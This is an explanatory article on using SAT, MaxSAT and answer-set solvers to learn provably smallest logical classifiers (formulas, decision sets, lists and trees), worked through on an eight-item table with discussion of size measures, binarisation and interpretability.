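# Learning the smallest logical formula that fits the data: solver-based classifiers as an alternative to black-box models

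## Labelled examples, logical formulas and solvers

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Machine-learning programs build classifiers from labelled examples, which are past cases whose class is already known. Many of these classifiers are black boxes, models too large or too opaque for a person to read, such as a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. A classifier can also be a single logical formula, such as "A or (C and not B)", where A, B and C are yes/no properties of the case. Logic solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of logical constraints, can search for the smallest formula that fits a set of examples. If the search finishes, the solver also proves that no smaller formula fits. Most of this work concerns tabular data, with one row per case and one column per property.

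### The task, on eight items

Each row of the table is an example, and each column is a feature, a property that is either present (1) or absent (0). One extra column holds the label. The task is to find a formula over the features that reproduces the label column. *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) uses a table of eight items with features A to E and a label H, which is small enough to work through by hand. The last two columns below check a candidate formula, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

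| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Label H | C ∧ ¬B | A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

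The formula classifies all eight items correctly. Items 1 and 2 have A, while items 5 and 6 lack A but have C without B. Item 4 has C but also has B, which makes the bracket false. A classifier with no errors on its training examples is called a perfect classifier. The single feature C would be shorter and would misclassify only items 2 and 4. A classifier that accepts some training errors in exchange for smaller size is called a sparse classifier.

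A perfect classifier for this table needs at least three features, and the table is small enough to check this by hand. Items 4 and 5 differ only in B and have different labels, so every perfect classifier must use B. Items 6 and 7 differ only in C and also have different labels, so it must use C as well. Items 2 and 3 agree on both B and C but have different labels, so those two features are not enough. The formula A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) reaches this minimum, using each of the three features once. A table with hundreds of rows is too large to check by inspection, so a solver is needed.

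The table does not determine how the formula should classify other rows. Five yes/no features allow 2⁵ = 32 different rows, and the table contains eight of them. Each of the other 24 can be labelled yes or no, so 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) different yes/no functions match all eight items but differ on unseen rows. Choosing one requires a further criterion, such as a preference for small formulas, and how well that criterion works has to be tested.

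A *literal* is a yes/no feature or its negation, such as A or ¬B. A *clause* is a set of literals joined by "or", such as A ∨ ¬B. A formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF) joins clauses with "and". A formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) joins groups of literals with "or", where the literals in each group are joined by "and". For example, A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) is in DNF, with the single literal A as its first group. The same function in CNF is (A ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ ¬B), which has four literals instead of three. A free-form formula may nest "and", "or" and "not" in any way.

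### Turning numbers and categories into yes/no features

Real tables contain ages, amounts and job titles, which have to be turned into yes/no features before a Boolean formula can use them. This step is called binarisation. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple method on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applications. Each category becomes one feature per possible value, so the employment column yields features such as "works at management level". Each number becomes a single feature with the median as its threshold, such as "the loan runs longer than the median". This gave 68 yes/no features. One formula that the solver found is, in words, "grant the loan unless the account balance is negative, the loan runs longer than the median and the applicant does not work at management level".

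Turning a number into a yes/no feature with a single threshold loses most of its information. *Minimising Decision Tree Size as Combinatorial Optimisation* (Bessiere, Hébrard and O'Sullivan, 2009) keeps far more by creating two yes/no features for each value v that a feature can take, one for "equals v" and one for "at most v". If a feature ranges from 1 to 4 and an example has the value 2, the "equals" features are 0100 and the "at most" features are 0111. An example with three such features becomes a row of 24 zeros and ones. Finer thresholds preserve more information, but they add columns, and each extra column enlarges the space that the solver has to search.

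Coarse thresholds can also make a perfect classifier impossible. For example, two applicants might differ only in the length of the loan, 30 months against 60, with both lengths above the median. After binarisation their rows are identical, so if the bank accepted one and refused the other, no formula can label both correctly. Yu and colleagues assume that the data contain no such conflict, which limits where perfect classifiers apply.

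### What the solvers do

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A SAT solver either returns such an assignment or proves that none exists. Solvers take input in conjunctive normal form (CNF). This is not a great restriction because, as the overview *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* explains, the Tseitin transformation efficiently converts any formula into CNF without changing whether it has a solution.

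The classifier is a formula over the features A to E, and it is still unknown. The solver receives a different, much longer formula whose variables describe the classifier, such as "the first literal is on feature A", "the second literal is a negation" or "item 4 meets the conditions so far". An assignment that makes the longer formula true specifies a classifier. The translation from the learning problem to the longer formula is called the *encoding*, and much of the ingenuity in this field goes into it.

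Trying every assignment is impractical when there are many variables, since n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. A modern solver instead guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. Whenever all literals of a clause but one are false, the last one must be true. For example, given the clauses ¬p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ r, ¬q ∨ ¬r and p ∨ s, the solver might guess that p is true. The first clause then forces q and the second forces r, which makes both literals of the third clause false. The solver traces this conflict to the guess about p and adds a *learned clause*, ¬p, so that no later part of the search repeats the mistake. It then sets p to false, the fourth clause forces s, and any values of q and r that are not both true complete a solution. If a fifth clause, p ∨ ¬s, is added, there is a new conflict when p is false, because the fourth clause requires s and the fifth requires ¬s. There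 is no guess left to undo, so the solver reports that no solution exists. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) states the same rule for reporting that there is no solution in its summary of this algorithm, usually called conflict-driven clause learning.

To prove that a formula is the smallest that fits the data, a solver must report "no solution" for every smaller size. Early solvers offered no way to check such a report. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, compact proof formats appeared during the 2010s that let solvers write out proofs for separate programs to verify. These proofs can still be enormous. One, for a problem about Pythagorean triples, takes up about 200 terabytes.

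A plain SAT solver must satisfy every clause, so a single mislabelled example can leave a learning problem without any solution. MaxSAT relaxes this requirement by letting the user mark some clauses as hard and give each of the others, the soft clauses, a weight. The solver then satisfies all the hard clauses and maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. In a learning problem, the hard clauses can define a well-formed classifier, while each soft clause represents the correct classification of one example.

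Answer set programming (ASP) gives the user a richer language. The user writes rules that describe a solution, and a solver finds the sets of facts that obey them. Jaakkola and colleagues wrote the core of their learner in only a few dozen lines of ASP. Some rules make each node of the formula either a leaf with one feature or an inner node with "and", "or" or "not". Other rules compute the formula's value on every data point. The solver looks for the formulas with the fewest errors and, among those, one with the fewest symbols.

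SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) adds arithmetic to SAT, so a constraint can combine logic with integer inequalities, as in A ∨ (2x + y ≤ 9). In principle, the solver can then find a threshold itself instead of taking it from a binarisation step. The blog post *Machine learning by satisfiability solving* suggests either using SMT or translating to plain SAT for learning problems that contain linear inequalities on bounded integers.

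These problems are hard in general. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey of solver methods in machine learning, Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out that this does not make them intractable in practice, and that decades of small improvements have greatly extended the range of problems that can be solved.

### Why anyone wants a formula

The usual reference, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), is a polemic against training a black box and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, because if it were, it would equal the black box and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. It may also match the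 black box's predictions while using different features. In American data on reoffending, for example, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation could state that a person's race led to a prediction when the black box never used race.

Rudin argues that black-box models often have no advantage, because simple models tend to do about as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful. On data about electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced a decision list with three rules, which are if-then rules checked in order until one matches. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged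 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

Greedy learning algorithms add conditions one at a time and never revise the model as a whole, and Rudin remarks that they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Solvers are relevant because finding those five is a hard search problem. Rudin puts constructing optimal logical models first among the field's algorithmic challenges.

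Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to problems with noisy outcomes, where identical features can go with different results, and acknowledges that neural networks dominate vision and language. Rudin argues that noise leaves many models about equally good (the "Rashomon effect"), and that some of them are likely to be simple. This makes a good small model likely but does not guarantee one for any particular dataset.

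*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with a readable additive model, which sums one curve per feature. The black box had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, and the additive model had 0.900. Predictors built from explanations of the black box scored up to 0.895, and the paper concludes that an accurate black box plus explanations performs well. However, the gap between the black box and the additive model is small, and the comparison did not test a logical formula as the readable model. The result also doesn't address Rudin's point about faithfulness, since an explanation can predict nearly as well as a model without computing what the model computes.

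The case for formulas also depends on short formulas being readable. Vidal and Ferry call simplicity a practical proxy for transparency, but researchers need to test whether people find short formulas easy to understand.

### Where the approach came from

Michalski (1969), in *On the Quasi-Minimal Solution of the General Covering Problem*, built a DNF greedily by taking a positive example, picking a few of its features that exclude every negative example, and repeating until the formula covered all the positives. The result was not guaranteed to be the smallest. Kamath, Karmarkar and colleagues (1992), in *A continuous approach to inductive inference*, first posed the task as a satisfiability problem. They tried to recover hidden functions of 8, 16 and 32 inputs from random samples and identified most of them, using continuous optimisation rather than a modern SAT solver. Their problems later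 became tests for SAT solvers, and the University of British Columbia's *Inductive Inference* page lists 41 of them, the largest with 1,728 variables and 24,792 clauses. Bessiere and colleagues looked for the smallest decision tree, a sequence of branching questions that ends in a class, measuring size by the number of nodes. Their SAT encoding needed clauses for every pair of one positive and one negative example, so it grew with the square of the dataset's size. They got further with constraint programming, a related method whose variables can take more than two values. It sometimes found trees less than half the size of the greedy ones, but did not prove that they were the smallest. In 2018 several groups returned to the problem with better encodings and much stronger solvers. Narodytska, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Decision Trees with SAT*, used an encoding that grows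 linearly with the number of examples, and found provably smallest trees for well-known datasets whose optimum had been unknown. In the same year Ignatiev and others minimised the number of rules in a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules, and Malioutov and Meel used MaxSAT to trade training errors against the number of literals.

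## What counts as the size of a formula

The 2018 studies variously minimised tree nodes, rules and literals. Which formula is smallest depends on which formulas are allowed and how their parts are counted, so a solver's proof of minimality holds only for those choices. The table of eight items is small enough to compare the usual choices by hand.

### Symbols and literals

*Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024) defines the size of a formula as the number of feature occurrences and connectives in it, including "not". For example, ¬(p ∧ r) has size 4, and A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) has size 6 because it contains three features and the connectives ∨, ∧ and ¬.

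The smallest formula that classifies all eight items correctly has size 6. Any formula that does this needs at least three features and two connectives to join them. These make five symbols, so a formula of size 5 cannot also include "not". Without "not", changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a formula from true to false. Item 4 has every feature that item 5 has, plus B, so any formula without "not" that is true of item 5 is also true of item 4. But item 5 has the label 1 and item 4 has the label 0, so no formula of size 5 classifies both correctly.

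Counting only literals gives A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) a size of 3. In *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023) define "complexity" as the number of literals plus the number of operators, not counting negation, so the same formula has complexity 5. Their operators can join any number of literals, so an "and" over ten features has complexity 11. This is between the 10 literals and the 19 symbols that Jaakkola and colleagues would count, since each ∧ in their formulas joins two parts.

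These differences affect which formula a solver returns. The equivalent formulas ¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r and ¬(p ∨ q ∨ r) both have three literals and complexity 4, but the first has eight symbols and the second has six. A solver that minimises symbols will return the second, while a solver that minimises literals may return either.

### Decision sets and decision lists

A rule has the form "if these literals all hold, predict this class". A *decision set* is an unordered collection of such rules. It misclassifies an item if no rule matches, or if any matching rule predicts the wrong class. Yu and colleagues give this smallest perfect decision set for the eight items:

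- if A, then 1
- if ¬A ∧ ¬C, then 0
- if ¬B ∧ C, then 1
- if ¬A ∧ B, then 0

The first and third rules both match item 1, but this causes no conflict because they predict the same class. The conditions contain seven literals. Yu and colleagues also add one for each rule's predicted class, which gives a size of 11.

A *decision list* is ordered, and the first matching rule decides the class. Their list for the same items is "if A then 1, else if B then 0, else if C then 1, else 0". It has three literals and four class labels, so its size is 7. The order makes it shorter than the decision set, because the second rule applies only to items without A and so doesn't need to include ¬A. However, the last rule is harder to understand on its own, because the reader has to work out that it covers the items with none of A, B and C.

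Yu and colleagues call this list optimal, but a shorter one exists under their own count: "if A then 1, else if ¬B ∧ C then 1, else 0". It has three literals and three labels, so its size is 6. No list can be smaller, because every perfect classifier needs three features, so a smaller list could have at most two rules. It would then have to pick out one of the classes with a single "and". No single "and" can do this, because the four items labelled 1 have no literal in common, and the four items labelled 0 share only ¬A, which also holds for items 5 and 6.

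A formula's size also depends on how many classes the rules describe. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, point out that some learners write rules for only one class and assign every unmatched item to the other. In the decision set above, the rules for class 1 have size 5 and those for class 0 have size 6. Keeping only the class 1 rules would more than halve the total, but explaining why an item was assigned to class 0 would then require negating all of them. The free-form formula A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) also describes only class 1, so it is smaller than the decision set (3 literals against 11) partly because the decision set also has rules for class 0.

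### Decision trees

A *decision tree* has a feature at each inner node and a class at each leaf. To classify an item, one starts at the root and, at each node, follows the branch that matches the item's value for that feature until reaching a leaf. A tree for the eight items can start with B. If B is present, the class is 1 exactly when A is present, and if B is absent, the class is 1 exactly when C is present.

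This tree has seven nodes. *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths* (Janota and Morgado, 2020) counts all nodes and uses the fact that a tree with n nodes always has (n + 1)/2 leaves and (n − 1)/2 inner nodes, here four and three. *Witty* (Staus, Komusiewicz and colleagues, 2024) counts only inner nodes, so the same tree has size 7 in the first paper and size 3 in the second. The two counts always rank trees in the same order. The tree is minimal for this table by either count, since each of the three necessary features takes up an inner node.

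*Depth* is the number of questions on the longest path from the root to a leaf, which is 2 for this tree. The decision list above can also be drawn as a tree, with A at the root, then B, then C. That tree also has seven nodes, but its depth is 3. The two trees agree on all eight items but differ on 4 of the 32 possible rows. These are the rows with A but neither B nor C, which the deeper tree labels 1 and the shallower one labels 0. Minimising the number of nodes does not decide between the trees, while minimising depth selects the shallower one, which does not compute A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B).

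| Classifier for the eight items | Literals or questions | Plus class labels or leaves | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form formula A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) | 3 | – | 6 symbols, or 5 if "not" is free |
| Decision set | 7 | 11 | 4 rules |
| Decision list of Yu and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 4 rules |
| Shortest decision list | 3 | 6 | 3 rules |
| Decision tree starting with B | 3 | 7 | depth 2 |
| Decision tree starting with A | 3 | 7 | depth 3 |

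### When the counts disagree

On a larger problem, counting rules and counting literals can rank the same models in opposite orders. Yu and colleagues argue against counting rules by comparing two rules of 80 conditions each with four rules of 10 conditions each. The first model has half as many rules as the second but four times as many literals, 160 against 40. They consider the second far easier to explain, partly because explaining a single prediction of a decision set takes only one matching rule. Their argument is based on intuition, as their experiments measured programs and did not test the explanations on readers.

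The choice of size measure made a practical difference in the experiments. On the benchmarks that all the compared programs could solve, perfect decision sets with the fewest rules had an average size of 29.6, including class labels. Perfect decision sets with the smallest total size averaged 20.6, and the smallest perfect decision lists averaged 9.9. Total size was also harder to minimise than the number of rules. Within 30 minutes per problem, the program that minimised the number of rules solved 579 of 1,065 problems, and the one that minimised total size solved 350.

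A decision tree with fewer nodes can be deeper. A chain of four questions, where one answer to each question leads straight to a leaf, has 9 nodes and depth 4. A full tree in which every item passes three questions has 15 nodes and depth 3. Staus and colleagues minimise nodes and say they chose this for simplicity. Janota and Morgado argue for minimising depth because a person needs less memory to follow a short branch. They minimise depth first and then look for the fewest nodes at that depth. This order also let their solver handle more datasets.

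### The permitted connectives

The proof that six symbols are necessary assumed formulas made of "and", "or" and "not". With only "and" and "or", no formula of any length fits the eight items, because of items 4 and 5. Some other connectives allow shorter formulas. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) treats the set of permitted connectives as a parameter. One set it lists contains a single connective with three inputs, x ∨ (y ∧ ¬z). With this connective, the classifier for the eight items has four symbols: the connective, A, C and B.

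A more natural example is a checklist, such as a diagnosis that requires at least three of five symptoms. Rosenberg and colleagues add an operator for this, AtLeast, which is true when at least a given number of its inputs are true. "At least three of five" then takes one operator and five literals. *BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) uses the same example to show how much larger the rule is in other forms, using counts from Rosenberg and colleagues.

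A decision tree for it needs 19 inner nodes, whatever order the features come in. The outcome stays open until the third "yes" or the third "no", and 20 different sequences of answers end at one of those points. The tree therefore needs 20 leaves, and a binary tree has one fewer inner node than it has leaves.

The CNF that both papers report has 13 clauses with 29 literals over 11 variables. Six of those variables are not features at all. They belong to a *sequential counter*, a standard encoding that adds helper variables to keep a running total, and a person reading the formula would have to decipher them. A CNF over the five features alone is easy to write down. At most two features may be absent, so among any three of them at least one must be present. There are ten ways to choose three features from five, which gives ten clauses of three literals, 30 in all. Free-form nesting halves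 that:

(a ∧ b ∧ (c ∨ d ∨ e)) ∨ ((a ∨ b) ∧ ((c ∧ d) ∨ (e ∧ (c ∨ d)))) ∨ (c ∧ d ∧ e)

The three parts cover the cases where both a and b are present, where at least one of them is present, and where c, d and e are enough on their own. With 15 literals, the formula is still much harder to read than "at least three of the five".

*Parity*, the function that is true when an odd number of features are present, is a harder case. According to *Separating Circuits* (2021), every DNF for the parity of n features needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups of literals, and every group must mention all n features. If a group left out one feature, two rows that differ only in that feature could both satisfy it, and the formula would be true of both even though only one has an odd number of features present. Each group therefore matches a single row, and since half of the 2ⁿ rows have an odd number of features present,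 the formula needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups.

Nesting removes the doubling. The parity of two features takes four literals, (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y). A formula for more features can be built by splitting them into two halves, writing a formula for the parity of each half, and substituting those two formulas for x and y. The formula for each half appears twice, so doubling the number of features multiplies the length by four. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023) uses this construction to show that n² literals are enough when n is a power of two. *The quantum adversary method and classical formula size lower bounds* describes Khrapchenko's method, which shows that at least n² literals are necessary. The method links each odd row to the even rows that differ from it in one feature, and multiplies the average number of links per odd row by the average per even row. Every row has n links, so the bound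 is n × n.

Parity is shorter still if the language includes XOR or allows circuits. XOR means "one or the other but not both", and joining n features with it takes only n − 1 connectives. A circuit, which unlike a formula can reuse an intermediate result, needs 3(n − 1) "and" gates if negations aren't counted. *Simplifier* (Averkov, Emdin and colleagues, 2025) gives both figures.

| Features | Literals in the DNF | Literals in a nested formula | "And" gates in a circuit | XOR connectives |
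|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 64 | 21 | 7 |
| 16 | 524,288 | 256 | 45 | 15 |

The large numbers in the DNF column come from its flat shape, an "or" of "and"s, and not from the lack of XOR. Berkholz, Kuske and Schwarz (2024), in *Boolean basis, formula size, and number of modal operators*, explain a general result by Pratt from 1975. If two sets of connectives can each express every yes/no function, then any freely nested formula over one set has an equivalent over the other that is at most polynomially longer. The proof first rebalances the formula so that its depth is logarithmic in its size, and then replaces each connective by its translation. This increases the depth by at most a constant factor, which keeps the size polynomial. The choice of connectives is therefore a minor matter in theory, but the difference between 64 literals and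 7 XORs matters to a person reading a classifier.

No language gives the smallest formula for every function. *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis* (2025) compares two ways to write a yes/no function as a polynomial, one using ANDs of features as terms and the other using parities. The AND of n features has one term in the first and 2ⁿ in the second. For parity, the numbers are reversed.

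### What one feature can express

The choice of features can change a formula's size as much as the choice of connectives. If someone adds a column F, defined as A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B), to the eight-item table, the smallest perfect classifier is F, which has one symbol. This isn't a real simplification, because the longer formula is now in the definition of F. The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever a program turns numbers into yes/no features.

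Jaakkola and colleagues compared three ways of splitting numeric columns on seven public datasets. The first is the fixed median split from their 2023 study. In the second, the solver chooses one threshold per column during the search, and in the third it chooses a lower and an upper limit. The table gives the average number of symbols in the final formulas.

| Dataset | Median | Chosen threshold | Chosen interval |
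|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Breast cancer | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| German credit | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Heart disease | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Hepatitis | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Student dropout | 7.1 | 6.9 | 4.1 |

Chosen thresholds gave shorter formulas than medians on five of the seven datasets, and intervals did so on six. Part of the difference comes from the program's stopping rule. The program raises the length limit one symbol at a time and stops when accuracy on held-back data has fallen below its best value twice in a row. Flexible features fit the training data with fewer symbols, so the program tends to stop sooner. They also slow the search, so some runs may have reached the 72-hour time limit at a shorter length. The table therefore does not show how many symbols each method needs for the same accuracy, and the flexible features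 did not always predict new cases better.

The symbol count also leaves out the numbers in an interval. One formula for the diabetes data predicts the disease for people aged 25 to 60 with a glucose value from 128 to 196. It has three symbols, one for each interval and one for "and", but it contains four numbers. With ordinary thresholds, the same condition is "age at least 25, glucose at least 128, and neither age at least 61 nor glucose at least 197", which takes eight symbols. The longer version makes it easier to notice the odd result that a patient with a glucose value of 197 counts as not diabetic.

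One way to measure this freedom is to count the options behind each symbol. As ten Cate notes, naming one feature out of n takes log n bits of information. In one of the datasets, ages run from 21 to 81. The median method turns that column into a single feature, which leaves the solver nothing to choose. With thresholds the solver has up to 61 options, or about 6 bits, and with intervals it has up to 1,891, or about 11 bits. In each case, the chosen feature counts as one symbol.

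Letting the solver choose the threshold sometimes helps. In the student dropout data, one useful column is the number of course units a student passed in the second semester. Its median is 5, but the solver chose a threshold of 2, a split that no formula over the median feature can express.

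## How a SAT solver finds the smallest perfect classifier

A SAT solver only determines whether a formula has a solution, so it cannot minimise anything by itself. A program can use it to find the smallest perfect classifier by testing one size at a time. For each size, the program writes a formula in conjunctive normal form that has a solution exactly when a classifier of that size fits the data. Yu and colleagues published such an encoding for decision sets in 2020, which counts size as the number of literals plus class labels.

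### The decision-set encoding

The encoding writes all the rules one after another in a row of N positions. Each position holds either a literal or a class label, and a label ends its rule. The decision set for the eight items fills 11 positions:

A, *predict 1*, ¬A, ¬C, *predict 0*, ¬B, C, *predict 1*, ¬A, B, *predict 0*

Three groups of variables describe the row:

- s(j,r) is true if position j holds feature r. The class label H counts as one extra feature here.
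- t(j) is the sign of position j. It is true for C and false for ¬C, and at a label it is true for "predict 1" and false for "predict 0".
- v(i,j) is true if example i still matches at position j, which means that it satisfies all the earlier literals of the same rule.

The training data supply the constants x(i,r), the value of feature r in example i, and c(i), the example's label. Six constraints then define a perfect decision set with two classes:

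1. Every position holds exactly one feature or the label: Σᵣ s(j,r) = 1.
2. The last position holds a label: s(N,H).
3. Every example matches at the first position: v(i,1).
4. An example matches at position j+1 if position j holds a label, because a new rule then begins, or if it matched at position j and agrees with the literal there: v(i,j+1) ↔ s(j,H) ∨ (v(i,j) ∧ ⋁ᵣ (s(j,r) ∧ t(j) = x(i,r))), where r runs over the K ordinary features.
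5. If an example still matches at a label, the label must be the right one: (s(j,H) ∧ v(i,j)) → t(j) = c(i).
6. Every example matches at one label or more: ⋁ⱼ (s(j,H) ∧ v(i,j)).

The fourth constraint does most of the work, and it is also where the features' values enter the formula. Item 4 has B, C and E but not A or D. For this item and position 3, the constraint becomes

v(4,4) ↔ s(3,H) ∨ (v(4,3) ∧ ((s(3,A) ∧ ¬t(3)) ∨ (s(3,B) ∧ t(3)) ∨ (s(3,C) ∧ t(3)) ∨ (s(3,D) ∧ ¬t(3)) ∨ (s(3,E) ∧ t(3))))

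If the solver puts ¬A at position 3, the first bracket is true and item 4 stays in the rule. If it puts A there, item 4 drops out.

These constraints must still be converted to clauses. "Exactly one" becomes a clause requiring at least one of the six options, plus 15 clauses that each forbid a pair of them. The Tseitin transformation converts the other constraints by adding extra variables. Not counting those, the formula for 11 positions and eight items has 165 variables: 66 for features, 11 for signs and 88 for matches.

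### Running it on the eight items

Size 1 fails because the only position must hold a label (constraint 2), and all eight items match there (constraint 3). They would all need the same class (constraint 5), but four are labelled 1 and four are labelled 0. Sizes 2 and 3 also fail. A perfect decision set needs a rule for each class, and a rule without literals would match every item, so there must be at least two literals and two labels, which makes the size at least 4.

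The table is small enough to confirm the remaining failures by hand. Class 1 needs at least two rules, because the four items labelled 1 share no literal. A is the only literal that matches none of the items labelled 0, but it does not match items 5 and 6, so another rule with at least two literals has to cover them. The minimum for class 1 is therefore three literals and two labels, one per rule, or size 5. For class 0, every rule needs at least two literals, because no single literal avoids all the items labelled 1, and no single rule covers all four items. The minimum is two rules of two literals each and two labels, or size 6. The two classes together need 11 positions, so the solver returns "no solution" for sizes 1 to 10.

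The solver finds a solution at size 11. The table shows how the items drop out of each rule and return when the next one begins.

| Position | Content | Items that still match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1–8 |
| 2 | predict 1 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | ¬A | 1–8 |
| 4 | ¬C | 3–8 |
| 5 | predict 0 | 3, 7, 8 |
| 6 | ¬B | 1–8 |
| 7 | C | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 8 | predict 1 | 1, 5, 6 |
| 9 | ¬A | 1–8 |
| 10 | B | 3–8 |
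| 11 | predict 0 | 3, 4 |

Every item gets at least one label, and every label it gets is correct. This is one of four decision sets of size 11. B ∧ C or B ∧ ¬D can replace ¬A ∧ B as the last rule. If the last rule stays as it is, ¬B ∧ ¬C can replace ¬A ∧ ¬C. The solver returns whichever of the four it finds first.

### Why the failures prove minimality

The six constraints describe every possible decision set with N positions, so "no solution" at size 10 rules out every perfect decision set of that size, including those the solver never built explicitly. It also rules out smaller sizes, because the encoding lets a rule repeat a literal. For example, writing one literal four times would turn a perfect decision set of size 7 into one of size 10. A solution is therefore proven smallest when the solver finds none at the size just below.

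If no perfect classifier exists at one size, none exists at any smaller size, so bisection would also work: the program could try a size in the middle of the range and discard half of the range after each answer. Yu and colleagues instead increase the size N by one each time because the difficulty can grow exponentially with N. If the smallest size is 11 but the known upper bound is 60, bisection starts at size 30. The solver may never finish that problem, although it could have finished every problem up to size 11.

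A version for MaxSAT solvers avoids restarting at every size. It starts with more positions than the formula is likely to need and adds a variable to mark each position as unused. Hard clauses require the unused positions to come at the end, and a soft clause for each position rewards leaving it unused. With 13 positions for the eight items, the MaxSAT solver finds the same 11 and leaves the last two unused. If no solution fits, the program adds more positions, for example ten, and tries again.

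### One class at a time

Yu and colleagues found that the solver should treat the classes separately, as the hand calculation above did. To find the rules for class 1, the program applies constraint 6 only to the items labelled 1 and allows only the label "predict 1". The items labelled 0 stay in the formula because no rule for class 1 may match them. The solver then finds two rules, A and ¬B ∧ C, with a total size of 5. A second search finds the two rules for class 0, with a total size of 6.

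Combining the two results gives a smallest decision set for the whole table. In a perfect decision set, a rule for class 1 must avoid every item labelled 0 whatever the other rules are, so the choice of rules for one class never affects the choice for the other. Each half of the problem still contains all the examples, so splitting it shortens the encoding only by reducing N. For the eight items, the largest formula has 6 positions and 90 variables, before the extra ones, compared with 11 positions and 165 variables in the joint search. This reduction matters a great deal because the difficulty can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. The joint search solved 196 of the 1,065 benchmark problems, while the separate search solved 350.

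### Decision lists

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, adapted the encoding to ordered rules with one more group of variables. The variable n(i,j) is true if no rule before position j has already classified example i. Every example starts unclassified, so n(i,1) is true, and it stays so until it matches at a label:

n(i,j+1) ↔ n(i,j) ∧ (¬s(j,H) ∨ ¬v(i,j))

In constraint 4, the condition for entering a new rule changes from "position j holds a label" to "position j holds a label and example i is still unclassified". The other constraints stay the same.

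The shortest decision list for the eight items has six positions: A, *predict 1*, ¬B, C, *predict 1*, *predict 0*. Items 1 and 2 match A and get label 1 at the second position. Of the remaining items, 5 and 6 match both ¬B and C and get label 1 at the fifth position, while 3, 4, 7 and 8 get label 0 at the last. This list satisfies all the constraints, so a search from size 1 upward would stop at 6.

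Solving each class separately no longer guarantees the smallest result, because the rules of a decision list affect one another. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a list of size 8 for the same table that puts the rules for class 1 first, but removing its superfluous third rule leaves the list of size 6. For longer lists, grouping the rules by class can increase the minimum size. Suppose a list tests nine features p₁ to p₉ in order, predicts 1 and 0 alternately, and ends with "else 0", and the data contain all 512 possible rows. Its nine literals and ten labels give it size 19. If the rules for class 1 have to come first, their conditions are p₁, then ¬p₂ ∧ p₃, then ¬p₂ ∧ ¬p₄ ∧ p₅, and so on up to five literals. That makes 15 literals, five labels and a final "else 0", or size 21. Putting class 0 first gives size 25.

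### Decision trees

Narodytska and colleagues divide the formula for decision trees into two parts. The first describes every valid tree shape with N nodes, and the second requires the tree to classify all the examples correctly. The solver searches for a tree that satisfies both parts at once.

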